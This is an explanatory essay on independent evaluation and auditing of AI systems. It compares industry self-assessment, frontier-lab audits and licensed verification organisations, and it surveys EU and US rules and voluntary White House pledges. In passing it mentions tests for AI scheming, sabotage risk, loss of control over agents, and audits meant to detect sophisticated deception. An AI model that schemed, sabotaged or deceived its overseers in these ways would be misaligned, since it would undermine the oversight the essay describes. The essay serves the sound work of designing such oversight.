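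To judge whether a particular employer's hiring software is fair, an evaluator needs to know how the employer set it up and who applied. Only the employer or its supplier has those records, and both could lose a lawsuit over a bad result. An independent auditor with a right to see the records is a better choice here than a university team with an ordinary account. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whether a system needs this kind of outside check depends on its use. A company might need one for a model that screens job applicants but not for the same model when it drafts emails.

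The same questions suggest a division of labour for other subjects.

| Subject | Who is best placed to test or report it | Who could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in an unfinished model | The developer | Embedded evaluators |
| Pay of the people who label data | The developer, which holds the records | An auditor who can see the contracts |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Non-profit evaluators and government institutes with inside access | A second evaluator with the same access |
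| Quality of answers in neglected languages | University researchers who work with speakers | Other research groups |
| Software for running shared benchmarks | Non-profit builders and universities | Anyone, if the code is public |
| Parental alerts and crisis referrals | Civil-society groups | Journalists, using the same script |
| Whether a chatbot suits a bank's customers | The bank, or a commercial evaluator it hires | A firm that doesn't sell the chatbot |

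The Oxford criteria are for choosing who is best placed to run a test once somebody has decided that the test is worth having, so they can't correct a shortage of tests on subjects that no government or donor cares about.

### Producing facts and judging evidence

A test produces a fact, such as that a chatbot chose the man in 53% of the pairs. Someone still has to judge what such facts imply about whether the system is safe to use. Buck, of Redwood Research, calls these two jobs "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" in notes posted on LessWrong. METR's tests of dangerous capabilities and Apollo's tests for scheming produce facts. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it judged evidence that Anthropic had supplied. METR did both jobs for its Frontier Risk Report.

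Buck doubts that the same organisation needs to assess a developer's overall risk and try to break into the developer's computers, because the two jobs probably take different skills. Buck also expects that when AI is most dangerous, developers will report most of the relevant facts themselves and outsiders will produce only a small share.

Separating the jobs would let university researchers and civil-society groups contribute findings without having to judge whether a whole company is safe. But the analysts would need more than the headline numbers, which can be as fragile as METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

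Analysts also have to decide what to conclude when a company withholds evidence. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. But if analysts fill such gaps with their best guess, a company with unusually bad security gets a better rating by not disclosing it. Kalkar and colleagues offer a third option, which is to report that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion.

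### Three designs for outside checks

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a system in which developers assess their own models and invite outsiders to check some of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed licensed "independent verification organisations", which would also examine companies that use AI.

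| | Self-assessment with outside checks | Audits of frontier companies | Licensed verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, with outsiders it invites | Private auditors, either for-profit or non-profit | Licensed evaluators assigned by an independent fund |
| Who pays? | Not settled | Not settled; options include insurers, customers and a levy | Companies, through a compulsory fund |
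| Who sets the standard? | Each developer, in its own safety framework | A non-profit oversight body sets rules for auditors, with government approval | Lawmakers decide which uses need checking, and a standards body sets the requirements |
| What follows a bad result? | The developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The auditor recommends changes to the company's board, and sometimes a regulator gets the full report | The company fixes or disputes the problem, the evaluator retests, and regulators or courts decide the consequences |

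According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. Only the first two are checks on the developer, because outsiders who add expertise are helping with the developer's own assessment. Companies can use this system immediately, without a new law or institution. Its main weakness is that the developer decides when and how deeply outsiders test, and can release a model that they think is unsafe.

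Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and the models that only its staff use. They define four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, which costs perhaps $1 million or more. The top two levels would involve continuous monitoring and cost several million dollars a year, but neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Only the highest level is meant to detect sophisticated deception. They recommend the lowest level for every frontier developer and the second level soon for the most advanced.

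They prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also think it is safer for the government not to do most of the auditing, because it already makes and enforces the rules. Their design suits the biological-weapons test better than the hiring test, because it excludes companies that only use other developers' models. It would miss an employer's biased hiring software unless the fault also showed up in an audit of the developer.

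Kalkar and colleagues address this gap. In their design, evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan that names the system, its intended use, the people it affects and the evidence needed. A licence covers one type of work, so an organisation licensed to evaluate AI tutors in schools would need another licence to test a model's hacking skills. If the company disputes a finding, a separate panel of licensed evaluators reviews it. The design is thorough but needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and bodies to certify individual evaluators, most of which don't exist yet. Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which could apply for such a licence.

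None of these designs lets the evaluator stop a release. If a tester found three days before launch that a model gave useful help with a pathogen, the Forum's system would let the developer decide whether to release it. Under the audit proposal, insurers or government customers might pressure the company, but a regulator could intervene only if the law gave it that power. Kalkar and colleagues expect regulators and courts to act on the findings, so their design depends most on new laws.

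### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models responsible for evaluating them. A voluntary code of practice also requires signatories to have independent external evaluations, including after release, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. A developer that signs and follows the code is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Brundage and colleagues reported that many developers had signed by about December 2025, but that Meta and Chinese companies had not. As Kalkar and colleagues note, the Act also requires developers to share information with companies that build on their models, which could help the supplier of a hiring tool assess its product.

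American states have passed several laws on outside evaluators in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues list the following, as of October.

| Law | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Lets a state agency approve verification organisations, but doesn't require anyone to use them | Approval by 2028 |
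| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state | By 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations; companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases | Passed in May |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether verification organisations would be useful | Passed in April |

Of these, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an outside audit, and it covers catastrophic risks, not biased hiring. Connecticut's pilot looks more suitable for a hiring tool because it concerns AI systems in use and the state sets the standards.

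An audit also needs standards to measure a company against. Brundage and colleagues found that existing regulations generally required developers to have a safety policy but set few standards for what the policy had to achieve. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm only that a company follows its own rules.

As introduced in July 2026, the federal FRONTIER AI Act would require audits of the largest developers every six months, but Congress hasn't passed it. The White House has relied on voluntary agreements instead. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier version of President Trump's executive order on frontier models described a voluntary collaboration with companies. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety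 Accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then.

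As of 6 December, these pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to check. Each company hires its own auditor, as in the Gujarat system that produced so many false pollution readings. The White House was considering whether to make the pledges binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

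### Who should have to prove what?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to relying on evaluations at all. Under current rules, a developer can usually build and release a model unless someone else shows that it is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Evaluators can't reliably meet that burden because their tests can miss dangers. These critics think a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. They also argue that evaluation draws money and talent away from campaigns for such a rule.

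They are largely right about the current rules, but a law that reversed the burden of proof would need evaluators too. American drug companies run their own trials and pay fees towards the government's review. The Food and Drug Administration then decides whether they may sell the drug, which it couldn't do without people who know how to judge a trial. Brundage and colleagues point out that approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. If AI evaluators develop their methods now, lawmakers will already have something to build on after a disaster.

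Even without a new law, evaluators can shift some of the burden of proof to companies. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that companies have to provide evidence to get a good report. This matters much more if a regulator, insurer or large customer is willing to act on a bad report.

The case for reversing the burden of proof is stronger for biological weapons than for hiring. A researcher can show with a few thousand CVs that a chatbot favours men, and employers can then stop using it. No developer could prove that its model would treat applicants fairly in every job, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A mistake about biological weapons, however, could kill many people before anyone could correct it.

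Another worry is capture, in which an industry gains influence over the people meant to check it. Kalkar and colleagues see early signs of this in AI. They worry about social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, and that the two groups share ideas about which risks matter. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government would not act if an evaluation proved that a hiring tool had rejected thousands of qualified women.

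Kalkar and colleagues compare developers, who can choose their evaluators, to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Those banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

Both audit proposals include defences against capture. Kalkar and colleagues would have different bodies write the rules, license the evaluators and carry out the tests. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body with many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. The body could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit. These measures make it harder for a company to buy a favourable result, but they do less about evaluators who already share the company's view of which risks matter.

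A larger and more varied group of evaluators would help with that. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and they proposed training professors and graduate students to take part in audits. They also recommended a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.
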